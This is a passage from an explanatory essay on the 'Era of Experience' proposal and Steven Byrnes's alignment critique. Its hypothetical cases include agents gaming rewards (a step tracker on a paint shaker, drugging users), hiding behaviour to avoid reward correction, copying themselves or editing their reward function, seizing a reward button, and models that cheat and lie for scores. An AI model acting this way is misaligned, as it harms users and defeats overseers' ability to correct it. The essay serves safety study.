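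An evaluation can also be grounded only in the second sense. A doctor who warns against the sedative before the user takes it makes a prejudgement, but the warning is a better guide to the user's health than the sleep reading is. For AlphaProof, the two senses nearly coincide, because a proof that passes a sound checker is what the designers want, as long as they stated the theorem correctly.

The argument against prejudgement mostly supports grounding in the first sense. Experience can correct a mistaken belief about what an action causes, such as how many hours of sleep a pill adds, but it doesn't settle whether the user wanted sedated sleep.

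### Why Byrnes expects correction to stop working

In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes (2025) agrees that future AI may learn mainly from experience, but argues that the plan for rewards would produce agents that don't care whether people live or die. A capable fitness assistant could attach the step tracker to a paint shaker, drug the user to sleep, or force the user to exercise. A Spanish tutor rewarded for exam results could bribe the examiner.

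Designers usually deal with such problems by training an agent, watching what it does, and changing the reward if they don't like the result. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* describes experts searching by hand in this way for a reward function that works. Byrnes expects this approach to keep working and making money until agents can plan around it. An agent that expects a correction can prepare for it, just as a person who thinks the cafeteria may be closed packs a lunch.

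The assistant in the example has a reason to do so if it judges the future by its original weights. By those weights, knitting earns 30 a day, but the correction would lead it to recommend the drug, which earns 26. So it gains by keeping the user happy with the knitting. Byrnes adds that designers would probably train away any early signs of such behaviour and think they had solved the problem.

Another difficulty is that, in the kind of agent Byrnes has in mind, a learned value function evaluates a plan before the agent acts, and the reward corrects that evaluation only afterwards. This is fine for most mistakes, but the correction comes too late if the agent has already copied itself to another computer or edited its own reward function.

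Byrnes tentatively pictures the two-level scheme as a pair of buttons, "good" and "bad", that train a small system to set the weights on a hundred measurements. If every setting leads to dangerous behaviour, choosing among them cleverly doesn't help. The three readings in the fitness example have a mild version of this problem. However, Byrnes offers examples rather than a proof that every setting is dangerous, and a network that takes in whole conversations can represent much more than a hundred weights.

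Silver and Sutton also mention in a footnote that one could treat the user's feedback as the agent's overall reward. Byrnes replies that the agent could then force people to give better feedback, or alter them so that they do, which is a cruder version of the child choosing which parent to ask.

Silver and Sutton expect correction to be gradual. If people became concerned about an agent told to make paperclips, the system could change the agent's reward long before paperclip production used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to the way people set goals for each other and revise them when they see someone gaming the system. They also expect slow real-world trials to limit how fast AI can improve itself. They don't promise perfect alignment, and they acknowledge that people have fewer chances to step in when agents act alone for long periods.

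This argument is reasonable for a fitness assistant that can only make suggestions, since the user can ignore it or take off the wristband. But it doesn't address Byrnes's point about agents that can anticipate and prevent the correction.

### Would cheating also hold back capabilities?

One commenter on Byrnes's essay suggests that developers will have to solve much of this problem anyway. An agent that writes convincing papers with false results isn't much use, so cheating might stop AI from becoming extremely capable until someone finds a real fix.

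Byrnes replies that a person could hold a reward button and press it only when sure of the result, for example after the agent has earned a billion dollars and the money has been in the bank for a while. This would get useful work out of the agent until it could seize the button. The approach wouldn't work for alignment research, because people can be convinced by wrong arguments about alignment and never find out.

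In the same exchange, Byrnes was too optimistic in expecting AI companies to fix the dishonesty of models like o3 very soon and without new ideas. In Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Paul Christiano argues that models increasingly cheat and lie to get high scores, and that penalties sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly. Correction can therefore go wrong well before an agent can resist it, which is also a problem for Silver and Sutton. But Christiano expects capabilities to grow even faster over the next year or two, so cheating doesn't seem to be holding them back as the commenter hoped.

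Another commenter thinks Byrnes worries too much about agents exploiting the reward function. The commenter argues that an agent is too weak to force anyone to praise it while its values are forming, so it never gets rewarded for doing so. It is more likely to learn some strange substitute for the reward, which then goes wrong in unfamiliar situations. Byrnes answers that capable agents keep exploring. A chess program learns early that losing its queen is bad, but it still discovers good queen sacrifices later. Byrnes adds that an agent that never stops learning will correct most of its mistaken values. The two agree that an agent might prevent such corrections by changing itself.

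### Rewarding thoughts as well as behaviour

Byrnes thinks a solution needs a reward function, along with a suitable training environment, that makes an agent care about people for their own sake. Designers should write the reward function as code so that others can look for ways to exploit it. Rewarding only short-term results might be safer, but it would give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. Byrnes doesn't have such a function but guesses that one exists, because something in the human brain makes most people care about others.

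Byrnes's *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) explains that a penalty for lying can apply only when someone catches the lie, so it is really a penalty for getting caught. If a lie to the user earns the assistant 5 points and getting caught loses it 20, lying raises its expected reward whenever the chance of getting caught is below a quarter.

A companion essay, Byrnes's *Reward Function Design* (2025), suggests that rewards could also depend on what the agent is thinking. The thought of a spider is unpleasant as well as the sight of it, so closing your eyes doesn't get rid of the bad feeling. Most people also feel bad about harming someone far away, even if nobody will ever know. Byrnes suggests that the brain learns to recognise other people when they are present, and that this detector then keeps responding to thoughts about them without unlearning what it learned.

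An AI version would require finding thoughts about people inside a learned network, which is much like finding the diamond in a world model. The agent might also learn to think in ways the detector misses.

In the discussion of this essay, a commenter proposes making agents risk-averse with the function u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw), where w is whatever the agent values. With α = 1, a certain gain of 1 has a utility of 0.63, while an even chance of any prize, however large, has an expected utility of at most 0.5. Such an agent would rather accept a modest payment than gamble on seizing power. The commenter's claim that this makes reward hacking impossible is too strong. If w is the number of steps recorded, the assistant will still recommend knitting, because knitting reliably raises the count.

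Another commenter suggests treating the reward as evidence of what is valuable. An agent that allowed for errors in its reward would be cautious about irreversible actions. The chess player and inverse reward design treat rewards similarly. A fitness assistant built this way might detect that 24,000 steps a day had no effect on the user's heart rate, and lower its confidence in the step count. This approach directly addresses the second meaning of "grounded", but someone still has to specify how the readings relate to fitness. Byrnes includes inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour, among the ideas the new field should cover.

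### What a simulation could show

Silver has since left Google DeepMind and founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to build agents that learn from experience. In WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path* (2026), he says the company will train its agents in simulations, where researchers can see how they treat others, including less intelligent agents.

That could expose some bad behaviour early, but a simulation contains only what its designers put into it. If a simulated user gets fitter with every recorded step, nobody will discover the problem with knitting. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton and Javed, the founders of Oak Lab, also believe that the world is vastly more complex than any simulator, so agents must keep learning. An agent that keeps learning could behave well in a simulation and then learn to behave differently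 outside it.

There may be no results to judge for some time. FutureSearch's *How Long Will David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?* gives early 2028 as its median forecast for the company's first public result, most likely in games or simulated environments.

Byrnes's *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) argues that superintelligent AI will be ruthless unless someone invents new techniques. One comment on that essay suggests that systems built from language models might keep human-like goals even after a lot of reinforcement learning, because they start by imitating people. Byrnes's 2025 essay accepts something like this for the chatbots of that time, but not for agents that learn nearly everything from rewards.

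Social Europe's *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* finds no compelling evidence that well-trained and monitored models will escape human control. It attributes recent misbehaviour to training for imperfect measures such as user approval and engagement, and recommends simpler measures that are harder to game, in narrow areas of work. For the fitness assistant, this could mean using the user's time on a monthly run, which knitting would not improve.
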